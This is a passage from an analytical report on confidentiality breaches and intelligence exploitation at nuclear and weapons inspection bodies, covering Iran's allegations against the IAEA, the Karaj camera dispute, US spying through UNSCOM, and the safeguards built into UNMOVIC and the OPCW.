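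Much of the rest concerned a panel discussion at the University of Washington in November 2020. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* quotes emails in which Zafary-Odiz says she would be uncomfortable sitting beside an academic discussing Israel's nuclear programme while she ignored it. The Jerusalem Post also describes letters and emails about routine consultations with Grossi, and records of his visits to Israel that were already public. The newspaper found no evidence that he had departed from neutrality. Both outlets are Israeli, but Iran's supporters do not seem to have pointed to anything more incriminating in the release.

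The documents may not have come from an Israeli archive. Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist at the Miaan Group, an Iranian human rights organisation, noted that Iran had published screenshots, which lack the metadata and timestamps needed to verify an email. The pages were numbered in Persian-Arabic script. Iranian hackers had broken into academics' accounts before, so the emails about the panel could have come from a hacked university account.

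None of these outlets describes an Iranian letter to the IAEA, or a list of scientists that the agency had supplied. Iran may have had reasons to withhold such documents, for example to protect a spy in Israel. But that September it revealed on television that it had paid Israeli employees for information, and the letters would have been far better evidence than emails about a university panel.

Contact between Israel and the IAEA is also normal. Israel is a member state and has given the agency a great deal of material about Iran. The documented flow of information is from Israel to the agency, whereas Iran alleges a flow in the other direction. The agency probably does reveal a little to Israel in ordinary consultations, because an official who asks about a particular building shows that the agency is interested in it, but this reveals much less than handing over Iran's letters would.

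### The Fordow pages

The IAEA has confirmed one lapse in handling Iran's information. It happened at Fordow shortly before the war, in which the United States bombed the plant on 22 June 2025. On 14 May, two inspectors there used pages from the design information questionnaire, the form in which a state describes a nuclear facility. They should have left the pages in the agency's working area at the plant but took them to Vienna. The IAEA reported that it returned them on 26 May, wrote to Iran the next day and regretted the "oversight".

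The IAEA acknowledged that the pages described part of the plant's interior, but said they contained nothing that compromised its security. In August Iran called the inspectors' actions a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrew its acceptance of both of them. The agency considered this unjustified because the incident "did not involve any breach of confidentiality".

The IAEA is probably right that nobody without permission saw the pages, since nothing published suggests otherwise. But keeping designs at the plant is supposed to protect a state even if security in Vienna fails, and Iran did not have that protection for 12 days. The agency has not publicly said where the pages were then or whether anyone copied them. It was also judging how serious its own mistake was, and outsiders cannot check that judgement without seeing the pages.

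The United States had other ways of learning about Fordow's interior. General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, said after the bombing that a small team had studied the plant for more than 15 years, including its ventilation shafts, geology and construction. The archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 also contained files on Fordow's construction. If the team had used IAEA documents, Caine would hardly have said so, but a few pages taken in May are unlikely to have made much difference to plans that old.

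### The claim that IAEA data aided the attacks

After the June 2025 war, some Iranians argued that IAEA data had made the attacks possible. Grossi called this an "absurd narrative" that September and said the agency did not share confidential inspection information with any state, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). His denial covers only deliberate sharing by the agency, and a spy inside it could have passed on information without his knowledge.

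Iran repeated a form of the claim at the Board on 8 September 2026. It said that breaches of confidentiality had disclosed sensitive information, which others "exploited to facilitate acts of sabotage against safeguarded nuclear facilities" (Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna, *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026). Iran did not name a facility, date or culprit. It referred to sabotage and not to the bombing, so it may have had older incidents in mind, such as the attack on a workshop at Karaj, where it suspected that saboteurs had hacked the agency's cameras.

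Mohammad Eslami, the current head of the Atomic Energy Organization, went further in an interview with the Russian broadcaster RT that November. He said Grossi had "in effect, become one of our enemies" and was "relaying information on to them". Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that the IAEA did not immediately respond. Anadolu Agency's *İran* reports that Eslami also called such conduct an abuse of an international organisation's powers. Neither outlet mentions a specific document or piece of information.

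Eslami's accusation is easier to test because he was responding to US threats to attack a particular mountain. Anadolu's Turkish name for it means Pickaxe Mountain, which is what Western analysts call a tunnel complex near Natanz. The IAEA's June 2026 report lists the 22 nuclear facilities Iran had declared, and the complex is not among them. Inspectors therefore had no routine access to it and probably had little to pass on, while outside analysts had followed its construction for years in commercial satellite images.

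The enrichment plant at Isfahan is a similar case. Iran told the IAEA about it in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. The agency still did not know the plant's exact location in November 2026. Iran says the plant was "subjected to" military attack. If the attackers chose it deliberately, they knew where it was when the agency did not. But they may have hit it by chance, since the Institute for Science and International Security thinks it is inside the mountain tunnels at Isfahan, whose entrances the United States bombed.

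Many of the other targets had nothing to do with safeguards. In June 2025 Israel killed military commanders as well as scientists, and in February 2026 the attackers killed Iran's Supreme Leader and struck command centres, air defences and missile sites. The IAEA does not track military commanders' movements, so Israel and the United States clearly had excellent intelligence of their own, which they could have used to find nuclear targets too. They had also long known where the main enrichment plants were, because the agency's published reports named them.

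IAEA data could still have helped the attackers with details. A declaration that uranium was in a particular hall, or a count of the centrifuges there, might have affected which building they bombed first. Nobody outside the governments concerned can rule this out. But the Board's members received much of that information legitimately in the Director General's reports, so the attackers would not have needed a secret channel to get it.

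### Member states that spied on the IAEA

Member states have spied on the IAEA, so theft of its data without its knowledge is a realistic possibility. In December 2004 The Washington Post reported that the US government had intercepted dozens of phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, and Iranian diplomats. Its sources were unnamed US officials, who said the administration was looking for material that might help remove him. They had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed their own government.

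In August 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that the IAEA was a target of US surveillance, citing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. Neither report shows that the United States obtained inspection files or passed anything to Israel. But anyone listening to a Director General's calls with Iranian diplomats could have learned what was in Iran's confidential letters without seeing them.

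Iran supplied further evidence of this kind, perhaps unintentionally, in a television broadcast in September 2025. Its intelligence ministry showed private photographs of Grossi, including some of his family at Disneyland, and said they came from Israeli intelligence. The ministry said the photographs proved that Israel spies "on everyone", including the head of the IAEA, according to Iran International's *Iran says it obtained secret files on Israel's nuclear program* (2025). If the photographs are genuine, Israel was treating Grossi as a target. This fits better with Israel taking information than with Grossi handing it over, though it does not rule out collusion, because intelligence services also watch people who work for them.

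In the best-documented case, Iran itself obtained confidential IAEA papers, presumably without the Director General's help. Israel and the United States have at least as much skill and reason to do the same.

### What evidence could settle the matter

Suppose Iran published a confidential letter that it had found in an Israeli file. The letter alone would prove only that Israel had it. Israel could have copied it in Tehran, intercepted it on the way to Vienna, stolen it from the Secretariat or received it from an official there. Certain details of the copy would help to narrow this down:

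- If it were an unsigned draft, or if Israel had filed it before it reached Vienna, the source was probably in Iran or in its communications.
- If it carried the Secretariat's registration marks or an official's notes, it came from inside the agency, although a hacker could have taken it.
- If it came with a covering message from an IAEA employee, and the agency could match the message to its own records, Iran would have strong evidence of a deliberate transfer.

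To trace a leak, Iran could also send the agency a letter whose wording differed slightly from the copy in its own files, then see which version appeared in Israel. This would help only with future leaks, and only if Iran really could read Israeli files.

The IAEA's Department of Safeguards logs activity on its systems, so investigators could check who opened a file and whether they had a reason to. The logs would work well for catching someone who copied files unrelated to their job. They would be much less useful against an employee who read a file legitimately and described it to a foreign handler, and useless against a tapped phone. Iran would also be unlikely to trust an investigation by the Secretariat, which is one argument for the independent commission Iran proposed in 2021.

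The best evidence that the attackers used safeguards data would be a target list that repeated an error found only in Iran's declarations, such as the wrong building number for a storage site. Such a list would almost certainly have drawn on the declarations. Iran is unlikely to see the attackers' list, but it knows which buildings were hit and what it had told the IAEA about them. It has not published a comparison.

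Israeli spying inside Iran is currently the best-supported explanation for most of what the attackers knew, because the theft of the archive proves that Israel could spy there on a large scale. Public reports explain some of the rest. Foreign governments have probably penetrated the IAEA's communications at times, though it is unclear what they learned. The claim that the agency's leaders deliberately passed on information has the least evidence.

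### From the 2025 law to November 2026

Iran's cooperation with the IAEA collapsed after the war of June 2025, but inspections had already stopped. The IAEA halted them for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, when Israel attacked on 13 June. Iran's parliament then voted 221 to none for a bill suspending cooperation, Iran International reports, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July. The law left the Supreme National Security Council to decide when conditions allowed cooperation to resume.

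Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how inspections could restart. On 20 November the Board demanded full information on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day. In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the attacks and the threat of more. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

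That June, a Board resolution published by the IAEA (2026) stressed that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally. Iran replied that it had not done so, and its *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026), a paper circulated before the vote, argues that Iran did not initiate the suspension of inspections. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any measure.

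By November Iran was refusing to discuss the return of inspectors. AP reported that Iran told the agency talks could not proceed amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the US president. Iran also said it was firmly committed to resuming safeguards once conditions permitted. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power reactor in September, so Iran had not cut off all access.

### How much did confidentiality matter?

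Confidentiality plays a minor part in Iran's own explanations. Ambassador Najafi did not mention it in his main speech to the Board on 9 September 2026 (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*), although his delegation had complained about breaches only the day before. He argued that attacks had made access to the bombed plants "materially impossible", and cited the rules of treaty law on impossibility and fundamental changes of circumstance. In a note that June, Iran's Atomic Energy Organization had called the attacks and threats the main obstacle to safeguards, according to Iran International. In his letter to Grossi during the 2025 war, Eslami protested mainly about the agency's "inaction" over the bombing.

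These explanations are partly self-serving. Najafi said Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with a law that suspended cooperation. Bomb damage also does not explain why inspectors could not visit undamaged facilities. The agency counted 13 of these after the June 2025 war, including the three units at Bushehr, but between late February and early June 2026 it had access only to Bushehr. Fear of another attack and a wish to keep some bargaining power are better explanations. Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

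Iran's past behaviour also suggests that suspicion of the IAEA was not enough to end cooperation. In 2012 Iran accused the agency of harbouring saboteurs. In January 2016, after agreeing to a nuclear deal that would lift sanctions, it began applying the more demanding Additional Protocol. It seems that Iran either did not believe that every secret it shared would reach Mossad or thought the deal was worth the risk.

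The timing suggests that the attacks and the Board's decisions were the main causes of Iran's restrictions. Iran passed its law within weeks of the first bombing and cancelled the Cairo agreement within hours of a Board resolution. The exclusion of the two inspectors who took the Fordow pages was the only restriction that clearly resulted from a dispute over confidentiality.

The attacks made confidentiality matter more. The IAEA wants to know what happened to the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium that Iran held before the war. On 13 June 2025, Iran's foreign minister told Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any move to another location. The agency would give any location Iran declared to the Board, which has asked for this information, and the United States would be among the governments that read it. Iran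 has objected even to interviews in which Grossi said only that the uranium was "still there, under the rubble" or elsewhere, as IMNA reported.

Iran therefore had a good reason to withhold the location even if everyone at the IAEA was honest and its computers were secure. It would also have had a reason if it wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. The agency could offer to keep the location out of its written reports, but the Board would then have to accept a conclusion without the evidence. The agency also cannot promise that the United States will not bomb a site after inspectors have visited it.

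## The surveillance cameras at Karaj

In June 2021 someone attacked a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, where Iran made centrifuge parts. Iran later said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the IAEA's cameras there. That is very unlikely, because the cameras had no means of sending data out. But one camera's recording went missing after the attack, and Iran kept the rest of the footage, which the agency appears never to have seen.

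### The attack and the missing recording

The workshop made rotor tubes and bellows, which form the spinning part of a centrifuge. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA monitored how many of these Iran produced, to tell whether any had gone to a secret plant. In February 2021, nearly three years after the United States left the deal, Iran stopped this monitoring, which went beyond its ordinary safeguards agreement. Under a temporary arrangement the cameras kept recording, but Iran would hand over the footage only once the deal was back in force.

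Sinaiee (2021), in *Iran Says IAEA Camera To Be Replaced After 'Meticulous Examination'*, describes the 23 June attack as a drone strike widely attributed to Israel, including by Iran. Iran first said it had foiled the attack, but satellite photographs later showed extensive damage, according to Israel National News.

Iran then took down all four cameras. The agency asked on 9 July to check them, but Iran did not offer to show them until 30 August. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), inspectors who saw the cameras on 4 September found that the attack had apparently destroyed one and severely damaged another, while two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the data storage from three of the cameras and sealed it without examining it. The destroyed camera's storage and recording unit were not among the remains that Iran showed them.

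Iran gave several reasons for not wanting the cameras back. In September, Eslami said they were unnecessary because the other parties to the nuclear deal had not kept their commitments, according to an Associated Press story carried by infonews.ca. In a letter of 28 October, Iran told the agency that it had no legal obligation to allow replacements and was investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack. Grossi "categorically" rejected that suspicion in November and offered to let Iran examine the cameras with IAEA officials present. *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (Davenport, 2021) reports that Iran turned inspectors away from the workshop three times that autumn.

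### Why Grossi called the hacking claim "absurd"

On 17 December Grossi showed reporters in Vienna a camera like those at Karaj. Masterson (2022) reports in *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* that he called it "absurd" to claim that the agency's cameras had been part of any sabotage, and said they "cannot be tampered with". These claims raise three separate questions: whether someone could alter the footage, whether an outsider could read it, and whether the camera could send anything out.

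The IAEA has described how its newer cameras protect their images. It has not publicly said that Karaj had this model, though Grossi called the cameras there standard equipment. A protected core inside the housing holds the image sensor, the critical electronics and the camera's secret keys. The camera encrypts each image and adds a digital signature, a code calculated from the image and a secret key. An offline camera saves the signed and encrypted images on a storage medium inside the housing, and inspectors later collect and replace that medium. Batteries keep the camera running if the power fails, and the housing is built to show whether anyone has opened it.

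If someone changes an image, the signature no longer matches, and they cannot make a new signature without the key. Checks on the time of each image also prevent an attacker from substituting an old recording of a quiet workshop. But a signature cannot stop anyone from destroying a recording or putting a misleading scene in front of the lens. Grossi's claim that nobody could tamper with the cameras was too strong, because a housing that reveals tampering does not make it impossible. According to The Jerusalem Post, he was more careful at the same event when he showed how physical tampering would leave a trace.

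The footage was encrypted, so a thief who took the storage medium from Karaj would have needed a key to view it. Footage recorded after February 2021 never left Iran, so a hacker in Vienna could not have stolen it. However, the agency presumably had older footage from the workshop, and a spy with access to that could have learned the layout. Grossi's defence of the cameras did not address this possibility.

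The hacking claim depends mostly on whether the cameras could transmit data. Grossi said that once installed they could not send data remotely, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021). Many other IAEA cameras send data to Vienna, but there is good evidence that the ones at Karaj did not. In August 2021, before Iran's letter about hacking, Grossi warned Iran that equipment that did not regularly transmit to Vienna needed servicing every three months, and that the equipment covered by the temporary arrangement was due for servicing.

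The cameras had no network connection, so a hacker could not reach them remotely. An attacker would have had to get hold of one, perhaps before the agency installed it, and hide a transmitter inside without leaving a trace. An intelligence service could conceivably do this, and Iran had already accused saboteurs of hiding explosives in a device. But anyone who could tamper with a camera inside the workshop could probably have reported on the workshop directly. A drone operator also needed the building's location more than a view of the machines.

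Iran's behaviour at other sites makes its suspicion harder to believe. An IAEA update of 26 September, also called *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), reports that Iran had just let inspectors service the monitoring equipment and replace its storage media at every site covered by the arrangement except Karaj. If Iran thought hackers could control the agency's cameras, it had reason to remove them everywhere. It may have suspected only the four at Karaj, but it had those in its possession and published no evidence of a transmitter or any other modification.

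Iran also had a reason to delay. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had resumed production at Karaj in August and had since made parts for about 170 centrifuges. Without cameras, the agency could not confirm this or count the parts. Iran may still have been sincere, since it had suffered several acts of sabotage, but the delay would have helped it either way.

### The settlement of December 2021

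The United States threatened to call a special meeting of the IAEA's Board to censure Iran if the agency did not get access by the end of the year. On 15 December Grossi and Eslami reached a deal, which the IAEA (2021) announced the same day. The agency would give Iran a sample camera and technical information on 19 December for Iranian security and judicial officials to analyse with inspectors present. It would then install replacement cameras at Karaj before the end of the month.

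Iran's nuclear spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, told the state news agency IRNA (2021) that Iran needed a sample camera because it could not open an installed one without the IAEA's consent. Grossi said other countries also routinely check cameras before installation, according to Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished* (2021).

This kind of examination can show whether the design includes a radio or an unexplained chip, but it is weaker evidence about the cameras that are installed. Suppose the agency brings five cameras, and Iran picks one at random to take apart and installs the other four. Competent examiners should find a hidden transmitter if all five cameras contain one, but if only one does, they have a one-in-five chance of choosing it. The published terms do not specify who chose the sample, so Iran may not have had even this protection.

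The agency also takes a risk, because experts who study a camera closely enough to trust it may learn how to defeat it. Inspectors who are present reduce this risk by watching the experts and stopping them from swapping parts, but the experts will still remember what they saw.

Iran does not appear to have published what it found. It let the agency install the replacements by the end of December, which suggests it found nothing alarming. But Eslami said Iran agreed in order to deny its enemies "excuses" to obstruct talks on lifting sanctions, so it might have accepted the cameras while still having doubts.

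The new cameras were at Karaj for less than a month. According to the IAEA's *Vérification et contrôle en République islamique d'Iran* (2022), Iran told the agency on 19 January that it would make the parts at Isfahan instead. Three days later, inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj and removed the cameras. They soon installed others at the new workshop.

### What happened to the recordings

The settlement did not cover the missing storage unit. Asked whether the attack could have destroyed the footage, Grossi said "we have doubts about that" and that it was "very strange that it disappears". Iran's Atomic Energy Organization replied the next day that sabotage had destroyed the records, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Insists Missing Video From Nuclear Site Lost Due To 'Sabotage'*. An unnamed Iranian official also said in Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack*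 (2021) that the agency should answer for failing to prevent the attack.

Iran's explanation is possible, since an explosion or fire could easily have ruined a storage device. But it does not explain why the storage device and the recording unit were both missing from the camera's remains. Somebody may have cleared them away with other debris, or Iran may have kept them. The agency could not tell which, because Iran had controlled the scene for more than two months before inspectors saw the cameras.

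The unit does not appear to have been found since. The IAEA's June 2022 report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, lists the data as "lost". The agency's servicing dates suggest that inspectors had last changed the storage in late May 2021, so the unit probably held about a month of footage. Davenport and Masterson both report that inspectors had not been to Karaj since February, in which case it could have held up to four months.

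The longer gap came afterwards, when the workshop had no working IAEA cameras from late June until late December 2021. Iran reportedly restarted production during this period. Even a complete set of recordings from before the attack would not have shown how many parts Iran made in those six months. Grossi said the agency's inspectors knew the production lines well and could piece together some of what had happened. By June 2022 the agency had concluded that it could not recover a full record of production since February 2021, but it still hoped to use the surviving footage to check whether Iran's declarations were consistent.

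The IAEA never got the recordings, which Iran kept under two seals, its own and the agency's. Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data* reports that Iran's acting envoy to the IAEA repeated that the agency would not get them until the nuclear deal was fully restored. On 8 June 2022 Iran announced that it would also remove the monitoring equipment used under the deal, including 27 cameras. Inspectors began taking the cameras down the next day and put them and their recordings into sealed storage at the sites. IAEA chief Grossi warned that the existing data would remain useful only if the agency could reinstall its equipment within three to four weeks. RFE/RL's *Iran Seals Cameras Installed At Nuclear Facilities By UN Watchdog* (2022) reports that in July Iran's nuclear chief, Eslami, ruled out reinstalling the equipment unless the parties revived the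 deal, which they never did.

The IAEA (2025) told its Board in September that it had lost track of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and that it would "not be possible to restore" this knowledge. The agency does not appear to have said publicly whether the footage still exists. Some of it went into storage at Isfahan. Israel and the United States have since bombed nuclear sites there, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them.

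### The price of leaving data with the inspected state

As a way of keeping secrets, the arrangement worked well, because the agency could not lose or leak footage it had never received.

The IAEA needed the footage to check Iran's production, but Iran could withhold it, even though seals and encryption protected the recordings from tampering.

Because the only copy was at the site, an attack on the workshop could also destroy the record of what it had made, and the agency would then be unable to tell an accident from a cover-up. If Iran was telling the truth about the missing unit, it had also lost the evidence that could have supported its account.

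Storing a second encrypted copy somewhere else would reduce the risk of loss. The copy could even be in Vienna if Iran held a key that the agency needed to read it. Iran could still withhold the data by refusing to provide the key, and a body that left monitoring data with AI companies or their governments would have the same problem.

The conditions for releasing the footage matter more than where it is stored. The 2021 arrangement tied release to the revival of the nuclear deal, which depended on the United States as well as Iran, so Iran could withhold the footage indefinitely without breaking the arrangement. If the arrangement had set a fixed release date, Iran could still have refused, but the refusal would have been a clear violation that the Board could have acted on while the footage was still useful.

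## Spying and hacking at two other inspection bodies

Iran has not proved that anyone used IAEA inspections to spy on it. But US officials confirmed in 1999 that they had collected intelligence in Iraq through the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the body that disarmed the country after the 1991 Gulf War. Another inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has an independent commission for confidentiality disputes, which the IAEA lacks, but there is no public record of that commission ever settling one.

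### UNSCOM's borrowed staff and equipment

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had to accept this as a condition of the ceasefire, and could not freely export oil until it had disarmed. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, expected a short technical job. He said in *Shifting Priorities* (Scoblic and Rice, 2000) that governments had lent UNSCOM much of its staff because the Council did not want a permanent bureaucracy.

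UNSCOM also had little money of its own. It relied on voluntary contributions and frozen Iraqi assets, a "very uncertain financial basis" according to the United Nations' *Seventh report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1994). At that time it had 41 staff at its New York headquarters, 23 in Bahrain and 69 in Baghdad. When it needed more people to assess Iraq's declarations, governments supplied them.

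Governments supplied much of the equipment too. The United States leased UNSCOM a U-2 high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, with an American pilot who was formally under UNSCOM's command. Germany and later Chile operated UNSCOM's helicopters.

In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), Ekeus described how he tried to keep borrowed staff loyal. Each expert signed a contract to report only to him and not to inform their own government. A government that wanted information had to ask Ekeus, who sometimes released an inspection report after deleting sensitive details, such as the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. He thought most experts kept to the contract, though some may have talked. He had little power over experts whose salaries and next jobs came from their home governments.

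UNSCOM also worried about leaks to Iraq, which seemed to be getting warnings of where inspectors were going. Ekeus responded by telling only the mission planner and the operations officer about the next target. The inspectors learned of it after they arrived in Iraq. This protected surprise inspections, but also meant fewer people knew enough to notice if someone was misusing one.

### How the United States used UNSCOM to listen

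UNSCOM came to believe that the Iraqi forces hiding weapons also protected President Saddam Hussein. They used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone who listened in to find weapons would also learn how Iraq guarded its leader.

The fullest account of what followed is a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine officer, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders. Ekeus approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. Some of the intercepted messages warned weapons sites that inspectors were coming, but the decoding took too long to be of use that day, and UNSCOM mostly learned how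 Iraq hid things.

The Boston Globe, in an article reprinted by Global Policy Forum, reported that the United States had supplied the scanners. Time and the Post reported that they came from Israel. Either way, UNSCOM depended on governments for the equipment and the decoding.

In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that sent the intercepts to the National Security Agency (NSA). The United States let only two people at UNSCOM see the results: Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. The NSA gave UNSCOM partial transcripts, whereas Israel had provided complete ones. US officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. They kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government, though they said it had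 been of little use for that.

UNSCOM had no way to check this. At one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at the raw material. The visit could have exposed a clumsy deception, but the officials still had to rely on the NSA to show them everything.

On 2 March 1999 The Washington Post reported a separate operation that UNSCOM had not known about. UNSCOM used cameras to watch Iraqi sites, and in 1996 it installed equipment to send the images to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* says the Post reported that US technicians had hidden antennas in this equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds that the Post described the technicians as intelligence operatives.

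The radio operation is well established because US officials described it themselves. The hidden antennas remain an allegation, since the Post relied on unnamed officials and documents, and the White House would not comment on whether information had been kept from UNSCOM. But the report was detailed, and it makes Iran's later suspicion of the cameras at Karaj easier to understand. However, UNSCOM's camera system was designed to transmit, so an extra antenna would not have looked out of place, while the Karaj cameras stored their images locally.

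### What those involved said

US officials had denied using UNSCOM's intelligence for their own purposes until newspapers reported it in January 1999. They then argued that the operation had served UNSCOM's mandate. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that they described the other information they gained as a byproduct of the inspections. This argument has some merit, because nobody could have separated information about weapons from information about Saddam's security at the moment of interception. But the United States sorted the information afterwards without anyone else's involvement.

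"Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!" Butler said, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). He was one of the two people allowed to see the intercepts, so he almost certainly knew about the eavesdropping and probably meant that it was legitimate disarmament work.

Confidants of Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, said he had "convincing evidence" that inspectors had helped the United States, Gellman reports in *UNSCOM colluded with US*. Annan's spokesman rejected this the same day, saying "We have only rumours" in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). He added that Butler had denied the allegations when Annan asked him, and that the Security Council was responsible for overseeing UNSCOM. As a permanent member, the United States could have vetoed a Council resolution ordering an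 investigation.

Ekeus defended the operation he had approved, saying that UNSCOM eavesdropped on Iraq because Iraq was spying on the inspectors. He said he had made it a multinational effort led by a country other than the United States. He said any undercover operation inside UNSCOM, if there had been one, was "stupid beyond belief", and suggested that this was more a matter for his successor's time. But the Post dated the camera equipment to 1996, when Ekeus was still in charge.

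By 2002 he was blunter, saying in The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* that there was "no doubt" that the Americans had wanted to use inspections to further US interests. He said they had sought information on Iraq's security services, its conventional forces and Saddam's whereabouts. He did not make clear which incidents had happened under him. His testimony is still credible because he had often criticised Iraq and had little to gain by supporting its complaints.

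### From inspection files to bombing targets

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes. The defence analyst William Arkin obtained the target list and spoke to almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. He wrote in The Washington Post that the folders UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used.

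By his count, 49 of the 100 targets belonged to the Iraqi leadership and the organisations that protected it. Only 13 were associated with chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles. UNSCOM monitored the suspected missile plants with cameras and had catalogued equipment there that Iraq could not replace. Inspectors need such a catalogue to notice when a machine disappears, but an attacker could also use it to choose the most valuable machines to bomb.

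Arkin did not publish the folders, so outsiders cannot compare them with the target list. Still, the evidence is much stronger than any Iran has offered for its claim that IAEA data aided attacks on its nuclear sites. Iraq was also unusual. UNSCOM had to investigate the security services because they were hiding the weapons, so its files covered barracks and offices that an IAEA inspector would normally have no reason to visit.

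UNSCOM had already left Iraq when the spying reports appeared, but they made it harder to send back. On 8 January 1999, Crossette wrote in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that officials and diplomats doubted the inspection system would survive, and that some feared for other UN disarmament work. The UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December, and inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

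### How UNMOVIC was different

The Council had asked a panel of experts how monitoring could resume. The panel did not investigate the spying, and 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. But several recommendations in its report, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), would have made spying harder. The panel recommended putting more inspectors on the UN's payroll, buying monitoring technology independently, and keeping a "one-way only" relationship with intelligence services, which could give the inspectors information but should receive none in return.

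UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), adopted much of this. Its head was Hans Blix, a former Director General of the IAEA. His plan, submitted in United Nations (2000), made these changes:

- The UN would employ and pay the staff, who could not take instructions from any government. Experts paid by governments could serve only in special circumstances, with Blix's approval.
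- Intelligence would enter through Blix or a single official, who would share sensitive material only with people Blix named.
- A central database would hold inspection results and other information, which staff could see only if they needed it.
- A technical division would obtain equipment through the UN's purchasing offices and governments, and arrange its own network of laboratories.

RFE/RL reported that Blix said he would immediately dismiss anyone who followed instructions from their government. Ekeus was unimpressed by the claim that UNMOVIC was more of a UN body, because his own staff had signed contracts with the same obligations. He was right about the wording, but the change of employer still mattered because an inspector fired by the UN for spying would lose their income, whereas UNSCOM could only send a borrowed expert back to the government that had asked for the information.

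The one-way rule had an unavoidable gap, because the plan let UNMOVIC ask intelligence services for clarification and tell them what would interest it.

UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the US-led invasion of March 2003, so its rules were tested only briefly. No comparable revelation about its inspectors has emerged. In 2004, however, Blix said he suspected that the United States had bugged his office and home in New York, though he had no proof. UN contracts could not have prevented such bugging.

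### The OPCW's classification rules

The OPCW, based in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since it took effect in 1997. It inspects commercial chemical plants as well as military sites, so the treaty's negotiators had to satisfy companies worried about trade secrets. They wrote many of the confidentiality rules into an annex to the treaty, whereas states negotiating the IAEA's Additional Protocol left the details to the Secretariat and the Board.

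The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires a classification system with uniform criteria. The organisation uses three levels: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. The level depends mainly on how much damage disclosure could do, and higher levels have stricter handling rules. A state chooses the level for the information it submits because it knows its own secrets, but a cautious government can slow everyone's work by classifying too much.

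The annex also limits what the OPCW keeps centrally. Inspectors may leave photographs and plans locked up at a plant if they need them only for that plant. As far as possible, the OPCW has to store information in a form that does not directly identify the facility, much as the IAEA keeps environmental samples anonymous during analysis.

According to *Section M* (2008) of the OPCW's declarations handbook, each member state must protect classified information, including information from other states, as its classification level requires. The IAEA's rules place no such duty on diplomats, though this duty does not make a leaker easier to identify.

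### A commission without a known case

If a member state alleges a breach, the OPCW's Director-General must open an investigation. The annex also creates a Confidentiality Commission for disputes over breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. Member states can agree to bring it other disputes, and the Conference, in which all member states meet, can refer them too. The commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. Iran suggested in 2021 that the IAEA consider this model, and a body monitoring AI could have a similar one.

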